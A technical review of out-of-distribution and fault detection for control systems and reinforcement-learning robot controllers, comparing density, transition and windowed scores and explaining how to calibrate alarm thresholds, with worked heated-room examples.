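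A typicality test corrects this by raising an alarm for unusually low scores as well as unusually high ones. It assumes that abnormal data have an abnormal score, which isn't always true. If 49 of a plant's 50 independent sensors freeze at their averages and the other is seven standard deviations off, the score is 24.5 nats, almost exactly the plant's usual score. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem make the same criticism in terms of entropy. The test accounts for the entropy of the training data but not that of the incoming data, so a large divergence and a low entropy can add up to an ordinary score.

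### The choice of units

Le Lan and Dinh argue that the problem would remain with a perfect model and in any number of dimensions, because density depends on how someone chose to record the data. For an invertible function f of a single reading x, the change-of-variables formula behind flows gives f(x) the density

p(x) / |f′(x)|.

Converting temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change how inputs rank by likelihood, but a nonlinear conversion can. Suppose the water flow in a pipe is spread evenly between 1 and 3 litres per second, so every flow in that range is equally dense. If the data instead record the pressure drop along the pipe, which is roughly proportional to the square of the flow, the density at 3 litres per second is a third of the density at 1, and the log-likelihood is 1.1 nats lower.

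The extreme case is to map a variable through its own cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability of a value at or below x. The function's derivative is p(x), so the new density is p(x)/p(x) = 1 everywhere. For the heated room, this means recording percentiles instead of degrees. The target temperature becomes 0.5 and a temperature half a degree above it becomes 0.9999977, but both have a density of 1. Neither a density threshold nor a typicality test can separate them, although the log still contains the same information.

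Le Lan and Dinh also prove that in two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can swap the densities of any two points without changing the overall distribution. This affects scores such as logpZO that use only a flow's noise value, because many different maps turn the same data into Gaussian noise, and these maps place different observations near the centre.

The entropy explanation also depends on units, because an invertible change of coordinates changes the entropies of two distributions but not the divergence between them. In percentile units, the effects of the empty building's lower entropy and its divergence cancel exactly, so its average score is the same as in normal operation. Whether data count as "simple" therefore depends on how they are represented.

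The argument rests on Le Lan and Dinh's proposed principle that, with unlimited data, a detector should give the same answer in every invertible representation. An engineer could reasonably reject this, since the control cost is defined in degrees, not percentiles. But the engineer would then need to justify the choice of units, because a density threshold is equivalent to comparing normal data with anomalies spread evenly over those units, which is an assumption about what faults look like.

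### Corrected scores and their assumptions

A likelihood ratio makes this assumption explicit. It subtracts the log-likelihood under a second, background density r, giving log p(x) - log r(x), and treats a low value as abnormal. Its average over incoming data q is

KL(q ‖ r) - KL(q ‖ p).

The entropy of q cancels in likelihood ratios, and Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem suggest this may be why ratios have worked well on the difficult image pairs. Changes of units also cancel, because they divide both densities by the same factor.

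The result now depends on the background r. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem describe one method that fits the background to randomly altered training images and another that trains it on 80 million general images. In the heated room, no single background is right for both faults. A background with a standard deviation of one degree gives a ratio of 2.2 at x = 0 (the stuck thermometer) and -8.1 at x = 0.5 (the hot room), so it detects the hot room but misses the stuck thermometer. A background half as wide as normal operation gives ratios of -0.7 and 30.8, so it detects the stuck thermometer but scores the hot room as extremely normal.

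An input-complexity correction uses a file compressor as the background model. A compressor that needs L bits to store an image implicitly gives it a probability of about 2⁻ᴸ, and formats such as PNG store simple images in fewer bits. Subtracting L from the negative log-likelihood in bits therefore removes some of the likelihood advantage that simple images have. The correction assumes that whatever makes a file shorter also makes the likelihood higher. This is plausible for photographs stored as PNG, but a table of plant readings has no equally obvious compressor.

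Li and colleagues warn that corrections can worsen detection where plain likelihood already works. When the model learns from SVHN and the unfamiliar images come from CIFAR-10, likelihood alone has an AUROC near 1, and several proposed replacements do worse. Their own method combines a compressor-based correction with a better-fitting distribution for an autoencoder's hidden variables, and they report that it matches or improves on likelihood across a wide range of tasks. It is sensible to require this of a monitor's score, because the operator can't know beforehand whether the next fault will make the data simpler or more complex.

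A geometric explanation is that a region can have a high density and still contain almost no probability if it is very thin in most directions. *OOD Detection with Immature Models* (Montazeran and Köthe, 2025) summarises a method by Kamkari and colleagues (2024) that accepts an input only if its likelihood and its local intrinsic dimension are both high. The local intrinsic dimension is roughly the number of independent directions in which data can vary near a point. The method assumes that misleading inputs have a low local dimension and that the model can be used to estimate it. It would still accept the failed data logger's readings, because a Gaussian over 50 sensors has a local dimension of 50 everywhere, including at its mean.

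### Partly trained flows, added noise and probabilistic circuits

Montazeran and Köthe score gradients instead of likelihoods. For each layer of a Glow model, they compute the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the layer's parameters and take the logarithm of its squared length. A large value means that training on the input would change the model a lot. Changing the units of the data doesn't affect the score, because it adds a term to the log-likelihood that doesn't depend on the parameters, so the term's gradient is zero.

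They stopped training early and found that the partly trained models mostly matched or outperformed fully trained ones, with an AUROC close to 1 on nearly all the image pairs. Some of the tests pooled five images into one score, which makes detection easier. They suggest that the gap between the gradients for familiar and unfamiliar inputs can close again late in training, especially when the training images are simple. They say that early stopping also reduces the overlap when likelihood is the score. But Nalisnick and colleagues' models gave SVHN higher likelihoods at every stage of training, so the choice of score probably matters more than the stopping time.

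Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, tested the entropy account by adding Gaussian noise only to SVHN images, which raised their entropy. They scored the images with Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 and CelebA. AUROC rose towards 1 once the noise had a standard deviation above about 0.01. This is good evidence that a small increase in entropy can reverse the ranking.

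The operator of a working monitor doesn't know which inputs to add noise to. Kim and Yoon therefore compare each image with stored training images, using features from a pretrained network, and add more noise when the closest match is poor. Across ten dataset pairs, the likelihood then ranked the images in the expected order. The method worked about as well when the flow received only the noise. In that version, all the information about the image comes from the pretrained network, and the flow only measures how much noise the program added. The result supports the entropy account more than it supports using flow likelihoods. A plant without a suitable pretrained network also couldn't use the method.

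A probabilistic circuit builds a joint distribution from sums and products of simpler distributions over small groups of variables. Each node gives a likelihood for its own group, so a monitor can use more than one number per input. In *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026) average the likelihoods at many nodes over a batch of inputs and measure the distance from the averages expected in normal operation. They can calculate the expected averages and an approximate alarm threshold from the circuit, without held-out data.

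On tabular data and MNIST, they report better detection than with the overall likelihood or a typicality test. The node likelihoods also indicate which variables have changed. This could help with a fault like the one in which 49 sensors freeze and one is far off, where the total score looks ordinary but the individual sensors do not. However, the method has important limits for control because it handles only discrete variables, so temperatures would first have to be binned, and it assumes that the inputs in each batch are independent, which successive readings from a control loop are not.

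### Does the problem affect sensor data?

Many control systems have tens of sensor values, far fewer than the thousands of pixel values in an image. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* tested 47 tabular datasets from ADBench, an anomaly-detection benchmark in which most datasets have fewer than 100 features. For each dataset, the researchers trained a constant-volume flow on half of the normal rows, scored the remaining normal rows and all the anomalies, and compared the results with those of 13 other detectors.

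Plain flow likelihood had the highest average AUROC, 0.858. The next best detector averaged 0.836. Plain likelihood also did better overall than a typicality test. Its AUROC fell below 0.5 on only one dataset, yeast, where it was 0.465. Eight of the 13 other detectors also fell below 0.5 on yeast, so the dataset seems difficult for detectors in general.

The paper counts a failure as counterintuitive only if most other detectors do better and all of those lead by a clear margin. No dataset met this standard. The margin of at least 0.3 required in the main analysis is lenient, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it because no detector beat the flow by more than 0.17 on any dataset. A more serious limitation is that the researchers chose each detector's settings by its average AUROC on these same datasets. A designer without labelled failures can't do that, so the absolute figures are probably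 optimistic.

The researchers give dimension as one of two reasons for the difference from images. If each dimension contributes a small entropy advantage that outweighs its divergence, the total advantage grows with the number of dimensions. They reduced images to fewer, nearly independent components and trained flows on those. With CelebA as the training data and SVHN as the unfamiliar data, AUROC rose from 0.12 with 1,024 components to 0.47 with 30. Using fewer dimensions weakened the effect but did not remove it, since 0.47 is still below chance.

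The other reason is correlation. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, and earlier work found that flows learn these local patterns instead of what an image shows. The paper divides the estimated number of dimensions a dataset occupies by its number of features. This ratio is at most 0.02 for the four image datasets and between 0.39 and 0.81 for four tabular examples.

Plant data may lie between the two. Fifty sensors give few dimensions, but thermometers on connected pipes will be strongly correlated, and scoring an hour of readings together adds many more dimensions. The largest robot observations of Xu and colleagues are similar in size to small images. For cameras, some evidence supports scoring features from a pretrained network instead of raw pixels. The flow did better than every other deep-learning detector on nine of ten datasets of image and text features, although its AUROC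 was only 0.58 on the SVHN features.

Density scores can perform poorly even on low-dimensional inputs, as results on simulated robots show. The entropy effect can also occur in low dimensions, as it did in the heated room with a single thermometer. A benchmark will reveal this effect only if some of its anomalies vary less than normal data, such as those caused by a stuck sensor or a jammed valve. Such faults need a separate check, which can be simple. For example, an alarm that sounds when a finely graduated thermometer returns the same value twenty times in a row would catch a stuck sensor without a density model.

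## Should the monitor score the current state or the outcome of an action?

The choice between a state-density score and a transition score matters most when a motor or heater weakens, because a good controller can keep the system in familiar states despite the fault.

### How a controller hides a weak heater

Suppose the heater loses half its strength, so one unit of u changes the room's temperature by 0.25 degrees instead of 0.5. The day is also cold, so the room loses an extra 0.5 degrees at every step. The dynamics model accounts for this loss using an outdoor thermometer, and the controller slowly adjusts the command until the room is back on target. The command settles at u = 1 with a healthy heater and u = 2 with the weak one. The room stays near its target in both cases, so the state-density score remains ordinary. But the dynamics model predicts that u = 2 will warm the room by a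 net 0.5 degrees, and this error adds 12.5 nats to the average transition score. A joint density over states and actions would reveal the fault only if u = 2 were rare in the normal log.

On a mild day, with the original controller u = -x, both scores barely detect the fault. The standard deviation of the room's temperature rises from 0.109 to 0.132. The average state-density score rises from 0.50 to 0.73 nats and the average transition score from 0.50 to 0.55, which gives single-step AUROCs of 0.56 and 0.52. The transition score does slightly worse because it detects a weak heater clearly only when the commands are large, and here they are small.

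Commands are large at start-up. If the room begins three degrees too cold, a density fitted to settled operation scores it at 378 nats although nothing is wrong, and the score takes three steps to fall below 2. The transition score stays ordinary throughout, as long as the dynamics model is still accurate that far from the target. If the heater is working at half strength, however, the room ends the first step 0.75 degrees below the prediction, and the transition score is 28 nats.

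### How PEDM scores an outcome

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2023) introduces a detector, the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM), that scores the outcome of each action. It monitors controllers trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward.

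The trained controller first runs in normal conditions while a program records each state, action and next state. An ensemble of five neural networks then learns to predict the next state from the current state and action. Each network trains on its own bootstrap sample, drawn from the recordings with replacement. It outputs a mean and a variance for every state quantity, and training minimises the Gaussian transition score.

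In operation, PEDM draws 200 possible next states from each network's prediction, or 1,000 in all. For each sample ŝ, it computes the mean squared difference from the observed next state s′ over the D state quantities,

d = (1/D) Σᵢ (ŝᵢ - s′ᵢ)²,

and the smallest of the 1,000 values is the anomaly score. One close prediction is therefore enough to make a transition count as normal. Haider and colleagues also tried the mean, the median and the largest value, and the smallest worked best in all their scenarios.

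This score is the distance from the observed outcome to the nearest sample, not a likelihood. In the heated room example, with all five networks predicting correctly, the nearest sample is typically less than a thousandth of a degree away when the model predicts 0.20 and the room reaches 0.25. When the model predicts 0.02 and the room reaches 0.42, the nearest sample is about 0.08 degrees away. The score is close to zero anywhere inside the cloud of samples and grows outside it. With enough samples, some would land near any observation, even an abnormal one, and the score would no longer be useful. Haider and colleagues mention this risk but did not encounter it with 200 samples per network and states of 5 to 23 quantities.

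### Four simulated tasks

The main tests used a cart that balances a pole (Cartpole), a running two-legged robot (HalfCheetah), and robot arms that push an object (Pusher) or reach for a target (Reacher). Haider and colleagues trained a controller for each with TD3, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for continuous actions. They recorded 50 normal episodes per task and used 90% of the data to train the detectors and the rest to validate them.

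Haider and colleagues then changed one thing at a time. They multiplied the robot's mass, scaled its actions, added a constant or random noise to the actions, or pushed one body part with a steady force. Minor disturbances changed the original values by 1% or applied a weak force, and severe ones changed them by up to 100% or applied a strong force. Each disturbance began at a random moment and lasted until the end of the episode. They ran 100 episodes per disturbance and labelled the steps before the onset as normal and those after it as abnormal.

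AUROCs for the severe disturbances were as follows. The nearest-neighbour detectors score an observation by its distance to the most similar training data.

| Task | Gaussian density of states | Nearest neighbours, states only | Nearest neighbours, whole transitions | PEDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.96 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Pusher | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
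| Reacher | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.90 |

Comparing PEDM with the Gaussian makes scoring outcomes look more important than it is. On HalfCheetah, a nearest-neighbour detector that used only states came within 0.01 of PEDM, so most of the Gaussian's deficit there came from its poor fit to the states. Cartpole is the clear case for scoring outcomes. Its controller corrected even strong disturbances so well that reward fell by only 2% and the pole stayed in familiar positions, so the states alone gave little sign of the disturbance.

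With minor disturbances, PEDM's AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.58, and reward changed by at most 1%. Haider and colleagues consider these misses acceptable because the controller still performed normally. The Gaussian was worse than chance, at 0.27 on Cartpole and 0.23 on Pusher. In both tasks, the robot moves briefly from its starting position to a stable one and stays there. This movement is rare in the training data, so the Gaussian gives it high anomaly scores, but it usually comes before the disturbance, when the correct label is "normal".

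Comparing later steps with earlier ones can also make a detector look better than it is. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) took entirely normal runs and labelled the later part of each as abnormal. Eight of its 15 detectors, including PEDM, still separated the two parts, because their scores drift during an ordinary episode. PEDM's results on minor disturbances suggest that this drift was small in the four tasks above, since a large drift would have produced a high AUROC even for a 1% disturbance.

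### Sampled distance, likelihood and variance

Haider and colleagues also computed other scores from the same five networks. The exact likelihood of the observed next state gave AUROCs of 0.95, 0.84, 0.81 and 0.87 on the four tasks, in the order of the table. The sampled distance gave 0.96, 0.93, 0.85 and 0.89. (The paper itself reports slightly different Reacher values here and in its main results.) The variance of the samples, which ignores the observed outcome, gave only 0.49, 0.70, 0.74 and 0.48. This is probably because the networks agreed on the same wrong predictions, as an ensemble would after the heater weakens.

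Haider and colleagues attribute the advantage of sampling to the typical set, the region away from the density's peak where samples in many dimensions fall. Overconfident predictions may be an additional, simpler reason. The likelihood divides each squared error by the predicted variance, so a single overconfident prediction can dominate the score. If a network predicts a joint angle with a standard deviation of 0.001 and misses by 0.005, that one quantity adds 12.5 nats, while its squared error is only 0.000025. The sampled distance avoids this problem but depends on units, because quantities with large numerical values contribute most of the distance. The state quantities therefore need to be put on comparable scales first.

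The ranking was reversed in a later experiment. Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, trained a world model on normal operation only. The model forecasts camera images and joint readings from recent history and actions. Their main data came from a two-armed robot that a technician operated remotely to plug in data-centre cables, and the usual failure was a dropped cable. The model's predicted spread classified 92.0% of the test runs correctly, compared with 87.9% for its prediction error and 89.3% for logpZO, the score that uses only a flow's noise value. The test set contained seven normal runs and nine failures, so the gap between predicted spread and prediction error amounts to less than one run, which is too little evidence to prefer predicted spread in general.

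A world model's uncertainty can still rise when the dynamics change. Ward and colleagues halved or removed the friction of a T-shaped block that a simulated robot was pushing, and the uncertainty scores rose. The model's input is a history of states and actions, so it includes the outcomes of earlier pushes. Once the block has slid too far a few times, that history is unfamiliar. PEDM's networks receive only the current state and action, which may look normal whatever the friction is.

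### Slow sensor drift

The sensor-noise benchmark in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* uses seven simulated tasks and four sensor faults. One or more sensors receive fresh random noise, drop to zero, read too high or too low by a constant factor, or drift further from the true value over time. The benchmark also changes the wind, gravity and the robot's parts.

Its main detector, RIQN (recurrent implicit quantile network), predicts future observations from past ones without using the actions. A recurrent network keeps a memory of earlier observations and generates samples of the next one. The detector can feed these samples back in to predict 10 or 20 steps ahead. Its score is the average absolute difference between the samples and the actual observation.

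Haider and colleagues ran PEDM on the same four sensor faults. Its AUROC was at least 0.87 for the first three faults on every task. For the fourth, drift, it ranged from 0.57 on CartPole to 1.00 on Acrobot, and was between 0.63 and 0.77 on four of the other tasks. PEDM's average over the faults was higher than RIQN's published results on three tasks and lower on four.

Haider and colleagues note that drift also reduced reward the least, which may make the misses less serious. But their version of the fault seems to have been milder than the original, since it lowered HalfCheetah's reward by less than 1%, compared with 29% in the benchmark paper. They also could not reproduce RIQN's published results, so the comparison between the two detectors is weak.

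In the heated room, drift can be harmful and still hard to detect. Suppose the thermometer's error grows by 0.005 degrees per step and has reached half a degree. The controller, u = -x, acts on the false reading and cools the room until the reading is nearly back on target. The reading averages 0.09 degrees above the target, while the room is about 0.41 degrees below it. On average, each new reading is only 0.055 degrees higher than the model predicts, so the average transition score rises from 0.50 to 0.65 nats.

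Predicting further ahead lets small errors accumulate. RIQN detected drift better with longer horizons, although its average over all faults hardly changed. However, a monitor that predicts 20 steps ahead must wait 20 steps to check the prediction. In the heated room, an initial deviation almost vanishes after ten steps, so the best ten-step prediction is the room's ordinary spread of temperatures. The ten-step score is therefore nearly the same as the state-density score, which averages 0.85 nats during the drift. That is better than 0.65 but still too low to raise an alarm on any single reading.

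### DEEDEE and disturbances that persist

Nasvytis and colleagues proposed tests in which the disturbance at each step depends on earlier disturbances. They expected detectors based on prediction error to do poorly, because a disturbance that changes slowly may have little effect on any one transition. The disturbance corrupts the observations in one set of tests, and in the other it alters the state before the simulator computes the next one. Their own detector, DEXTER, computes 794 statistics for each sensor over a window of readings.

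*DEEDEE* replaces the 794 statistics with two. The first is the mean of the last ten readings. The second measures how closely the latest reading matches the others in the window,

k = s · exp(-Σᵢ (x_latest - xᵢ)²/σ²),

where s and σ are constants that the designer sets. For each sensor, an isolation forest turns the two numbers into a score. This method splits the training data at random, and counts a point as unusual if a few splits are enough to separate it from the rest. The final score is the average over the sensors. DEEDEE uses neither the actions nor a dynamics model, and it trained in about two seconds, compared with four minutes for PEDM and 20 for DEXTER.

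On the persistent disturbances, DEEDEE had a higher AUROC than PEDM in 23 of 24 tests. The exception in the paper's results was strong observation noise on Reacher, where PEDM scored 0.87 and DEEDEE 0.82, although the text of the paper gives the count as 24. When the disturbance altered the state, PEDM scored between 0.50 and 0.66 and DEEDEE between 0.70 and 0.87.

Results on the disturbances from Haider and colleagues were mixed. For severe changes to the actions or a strong force on Reacher, PEDM scored 0.95 to 0.99 and DEEDEE only 0.65 to 0.72. On Pusher, DEEDEE did better in most cases, but its results there are hard to interpret because it scored 0.84 or 0.85 for every minor disturbance and no higher for the severe ones. A real response should grow with the size of the disturbance, so DEEDEE may instead have detected the difference between the arm's early movement and its later rest.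 PEDM also scored about 0.8 for most minor disturbances in this rerun, far above the 0.58 that Haider and colleagues reported.

DEEDEE's second statistic could detect the stuck thermometer that density scores miss. All ten readings would be equal, so k would take its largest possible value, s, which would almost never happen with a noisy sensor.

### A guaranteed detection rate

*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) claims a guaranteed detection rate. Its detector, COTD, consists of five variational autoencoders that reconstruct the next state, with the current state as an extra input. COTD raises an alarm if all five reconstruction errors for a transition exceed a threshold. In four simulated tasks with altered physics or perturbed actions, COTD's AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.81, and PEDM's from 0.65 to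 0.80.

The guaranteed detection rate is 1 - δ, where the operator chooses δ, and the threshold is computed only from normal data. With δ = 0.05, the procedure sets the threshold at the 5th percentile of the errors in normal operation. If a fault never makes errors smaller, at least 95% of one autoencoder's errors during the fault will exceed the threshold, but so will 95% of its errors in normal operation. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false positive rate, and they use five models to reduce false positives. This weakens the guarantee, because all five errors must exceed the threshold to raise an alarm, and a fault may push only four of them over it.

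A threshold at the 95th percentile of scores on normal data would limit false alarms to about 5% if conditions stayed normal, but it wouldn't guarantee a useful detection rate. For the half-strength heater on a mild day, such a threshold on the transition score would flag about 6% of steps. Setting the threshold from normal data alone can't guarantee a higher rate, because those data don't show how much a future fault will change the score. This doesn't affect COTD's AUROCs, which don't depend on a threshold.

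### Predicting backwards as well as forwards

A large prediction error can simply mean that a transition was hard to predict, as when a robot's foot hits the ground. Mittag and colleagues tried to correct for this with a second model that predicts the previous state from the next state and the action. Their score, ACTI, starts from the difference

log q_f(s′ | s, a) - log q_r(s | s′, a),

where q_f is the forward model and q_r the reverse one. If a transition is equally hard to predict in both directions, the difficulty should cancel. ACTI then measures how far this difference departs from its usual value at the same time step of a normal episode, and averages the result over the last 20 steps.

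The test covered six simulated tasks with ten separately trained controllers for each. To remove the effect of drifting scores, Mittag and colleagues compared each score after the onset of a fault with the score at the same time step in a normal run from the same starting conditions. Average AUROCs over the four faults that they could apply to every task were:

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| ACTI | 0.958 |
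| ACTI without actions | 0.949 |
| PEDM | 0.917 |
| Prediction error of a single network | 0.911 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.864 |
| Gaussian distance, states and actions | 0.862 |
| Gaussian distance, states only | 0.827 |
| Kernel density of states | 0.715 |

A kernel density is a smooth curve built by placing a small bump on each recorded state.

Mittag and colleagues also tested the forward model alone, with the same calibration and averaging, and found no benefit from adding the reverse model. The forward model's AUROC was 0.002 higher than ACTI's, a difference that could easily be chance, and it raised alarms about two steps sooner. They therefore recommend the forward-only version. They suggest that the reverse model doesn't help because calibrating each time step already corrects for transitions that are always hard to predict, and because the two models' errors may be correlated,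 since both learn from the same transitions.

Bayes' rule gives another reason to doubt the contrast. If both models were perfect, the difference would equal log p(s′ | a) - log p(s | a). This measures only how common the new state is relative to the old one, given the action, not whether the old state normally leads to the new one. The models in the experiment are approximations, so their difference can contain other information, but better models would not necessarily make it more useful.

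ACTI's lead over PEDM may come mostly from averaging over multiple steps. At the middle level of severity, averaging over 20 steps instead of using single steps raised ACTI's AUROC by 0.040, about as much as its whole lead of 0.041. PEDM, as Haider and colleagues designed it, scores each step separately. However, ACTI is much faster, taking 1.7 microseconds per transition compared with 222 for PEDM.

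Including the action raised ACTI's AUROC by only 0.010, although it shortened the detection delay by about six steps. An earlier trial with one controller, which compared later steps with earlier ones in the same episode, had suggested a gain of 0.09. Mittag and colleagues point out that their controllers nearly always choose the same action in the same state. In the heated room with u = -x, x determines u, so adding the action to a model that already includes x can't improve its prediction. On the cold day, the slow correction makes u depend on more than x, so the action becomes essential.

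### Choosing a score for each kind of change

The evidence favours a transition score for detecting a change in dynamics. Three of the four faults in Mittag and colleagues' main comparison alter the recorded observations after a run ends. The more relevant results come from separate tests that multiplied every change of state by a constant while the controller was running. On LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, the Gaussian distance for states had an AUROC of 0.55, compared with 0.79 for PEDM and 0.81 for ACTI. On Acrobot, a two-link pendulum, it scored 0.54, while a single network's prediction error scored 0.87. Operators who suspect a weak motor could schedule a few large, safe commands, since small ones reveal little.

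Detecting unfamiliar states requires a state-density score or a measure of the model's uncertainty, because a transition score stays low as long as the system responds as predicted. Direct evidence for this is more limited. Prashant and colleagues tested rarely visited states, such as high speeds, in otherwise unchanged simulations. COTD scored 0.77 to 0.94, and UBOOD, an older detector that measures the uncertainty of the controller's own network, scored 0.76 to 0.88. The test did not include a plain density score or PEDM. Where a system has a regular start-up phase, the monitor should compare start-up readings with those from earlier start-ups, not with those from settled operation.

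Sudden sensor faults usually disturb transitions strongly, so a transition score is a good first choice for detecting them. For persistent disturbances, statistics over a window of readings did better than PEDM's single-step errors. A slowly drifting sensor is best checked against a second instrument, because a controller that acts on the false reading will keep that reading looking normal. In the cooling plants, the disagreement between two thermometers exposed the fault.

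A monitor can compute both kinds of score, but averaging them seems unwise. When Mittag and colleagues averaged ACTI with the Gaussian distance for states and actions, AUROC did not improve and alarms came almost five steps later. Keeping the scores separate also preserves information that a repair crew needs. A familiar state with an unexpected outcome suggests a faulty motor or sensor, while an unfamiliar state with the expected outcome suggests unusual conditions.

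## Where should the alarm threshold be set?

A monitor that checks its score many times a minute needs a much higher threshold than the false alarm rate of a single check would suggest.

### How false alarms add up

A threshold that flags 1% of normal readings raises 360 false alarms an hour if the monitor checks ten times a second. Even in a short normal run of 200 independent checks, the chance that no reading crosses the threshold is only 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%, so the monitor flags 87% of such runs at least once. To flag only 5% of them, the threshold would have to flag about one normal reading in 3,900.

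In the heated room, this means raising the threshold on the transition score from 3.3 to 6.7 nats. The higher threshold reduces detection only slightly when the fault is large. With the half-strength heater on a cold day, the monitor still flags 91% of steps. On a mild day, it flags about 10% of 200-step runs with the half-strength heater and 5% of runs with a healthy one, so an alarm on a mild day is only weak evidence of a faulty heater.

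These figures depend on the checks being independent. The room's transition scores are independent because the noise is, but its state-density scores are correlated because successive temperatures have a correlation of 0.4. High scores therefore tend to come together, and a 1% threshold flags about 85% of normal runs instead of 87%. If all 200 scores in a run rose and fell together, the same threshold would flag only 1% of normal runs. A robot's camera images change slowly, so the correlation between its scores is probably between these extremes. Because the false alarm rate per reading doesn't determine the rate per run, it is safer to measure false alarms on whole runs.

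### Calibrating on normal runs

Split conformal prediction sets a threshold from a calibration set, without assuming any particular distribution of scores. An operator who accepts false alarms in a share α of normal cases collects n normal cases that played no part in training, scores them, and sorts the scores. The threshold is the k-th smallest score, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 - α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. The method works because a new normal case is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1 scores. The chance that it ranks above the k-th calibration score is therefore at most 1 - k/(n + 1), which is at most α.

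With 99 normal runs and α = 0.05, k is 95. If each run's score is its highest transition score, the threshold is the 95th smallest of these scores, and a new normal run has at most a 5% chance of raising any alarm.

A strict threshold needs many cases. If k is larger than n, no calibration score is high enough and the only valid threshold is infinite. An α of 0.05 needs at least 19 normal cases, and an α of 0.001 needs 999. A cooling plant has no natural runs, but its operator could count each day as one. Limiting false alarms to one day in 1,000 would then take 999 normal days, or 2.7 years of records. The 288 readings within a day can't be counted as separate cases, because they share the same weather and occupants.

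The 5% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 19 calibration cases, the threshold is the highest score among them, and there is a 14% chance that the actual false alarm rate is above 10%. With 999 cases, the actual rate will usually be between about 3.7% and 6.4%.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers false alarms on new runs that are exchangeable with the calibration runs, meaning that shuffling the old and new runs together would not change their joint distribution. For example, a summer day is not exchangeable with a set of winter days.

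A harmless change can greatly increase the false alarm rate. Suppose the heated room becomes draughtier and the random disturbances grow by half. The standard deviation of the room's temperature rises from 0.109 to 0.164 degrees, which no occupant would notice. But the threshold of 6.7 nats, which flagged 5% of 200-step runs before the change, now flags 95% of them.

The guarantee also does not limit missed failures. A random score calibrated to a 5% false alarm rate would detect only 5% of failures.

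### One threshold for a whole run

The simplest way to cover a whole run is to calibrate on each run's highest score, as in the heating example, and use the same threshold throughout. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called STAC that uses a constant threshold of this kind. It monitors robots whose controllers plan a short sequence of actions, carry out the first few, and then plan again. Successive plans overlap in time, and if the controller is working well, the actions planned for the overlap should not keep changing. STAC samples many plans at each step, measures how far the distribution of overlapping actions has moved since the previous step, and adds up these distances over the run.

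This running total never falls, so its highest value is always the last one. Agia and colleagues set the threshold from the final totals of successful runs, which bounds the chance of a false alarm at any point in a new successful run. However, this threshold delays the alarm, because a failing run must first accumulate more inconsistency than nearly all successful runs do from start to finish.

A constant threshold also works poorly for any score that is normally high at some stage of a run, as the heated room's state-density score is at start-up. A threshold set high enough to avoid an alarm when the room starts three degrees too cold would also miss a three-degree error an hour later.

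A time-varying band lets the threshold follow the normal course of a run. Xu and colleagues build one by splitting the successful calibration runs into two groups. The first group gives the mean score μ(t) at each time step and a scale s(t), which is larger at steps where normal scores vary more. For each run in the second group, they find the largest deviation from the mean in units of the scale,

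D = max over t of (score(t) - μ(t)) / s(t).

(Their appendix reverses the subtraction, which would suit a lower limit.) The width h is the 1 - α quantile of these values, and the threshold at step t is μ(t) + h s(t). For example, if h is 1.5, a step with a mean of 4 and a scale of 2 has a threshold of 7, while a later step with a mean of 1 and a scale of 0.5 has a threshold of 1.75. A score of 3 would therefore raise an alarm only at the later step.

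Each calibration run contributes only its worst deviation, so the band limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole run. A separate 95th percentile of the scores at each time step would also give a threshold that varies with time, but each step would then have its own 5% chance of a false alarm, and these chances would add up over the run as before.

### FAIL-Detect

Xu and colleagues' method, FAIL-Detect, learns a score from successful demonstrations and calibrates a band with α = 0.05 on successful runs, using no failed runs for either step. They tried several scores, including logpZO and random network distillation (RND). The logpZO score is the squared length of a flow's noise value. RND trains one network to copy the outputs of a fixed random network on normal data, and the score is the mismatch between them, which should be larger for unfamiliar inputs.

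The four simulated tasks were placing a square nut on a rod, moving a can between bins, assembling a frame for hanging tools, and passing a hammer from one robot arm to another. To create unfamiliar conditions, the simulation raised a camera by 10 cm partway through the run. This made the controllers fail more often. For example, the flow-matching controller's success rate on the frame task fell from 77% to 53%. Each simulated test of a flow-matching controller had 1,000 or 2,000 runs.

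The other two tasks used a real two-armed robot. In one, it folded a towel, and in the other, it set a fallen cup upright and wiped up the spill. In the altered conditions, a person pulled the towel during the task, the towel started crumpled beside a spatula, or the cleaning towel was green instead of white or grey. These tests had only 20 or 50 runs each.

The best score for each case had an average balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of failed runs that raise an alarm and the share of successful runs that do not, so 50% is chance. If a monitor flagged 5% of successful runs, a balanced accuracy of 76% would mean it detected 57% of failures. These best scores were picked after the results were known. An operator has to choose one score in advance and should expect somewhat lower accuracy.

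logpZO was the most consistent choice. In simulation, it was among the top three scores in 11 of 16 comparisons, and it came first in nine according to a figure caption or ten according to the text. RND was in the top three in ten and came first in two. On the real robot, logpZO came first in seven of 12 comparisons.

Half of these comparisons use "weighted accuracy", which deserves some caution because it gives little weight to false alarms when failures are rare. The formula, as Xu and colleagues print it, multiplies the detection rate for failures by the share of runs that succeed. On the can task, where 98% of runs succeed in the original setting, a monitor that flagged every run would score 0.98. logpZO did particularly well on this measure, while RND did relatively better on balanced accuracy.

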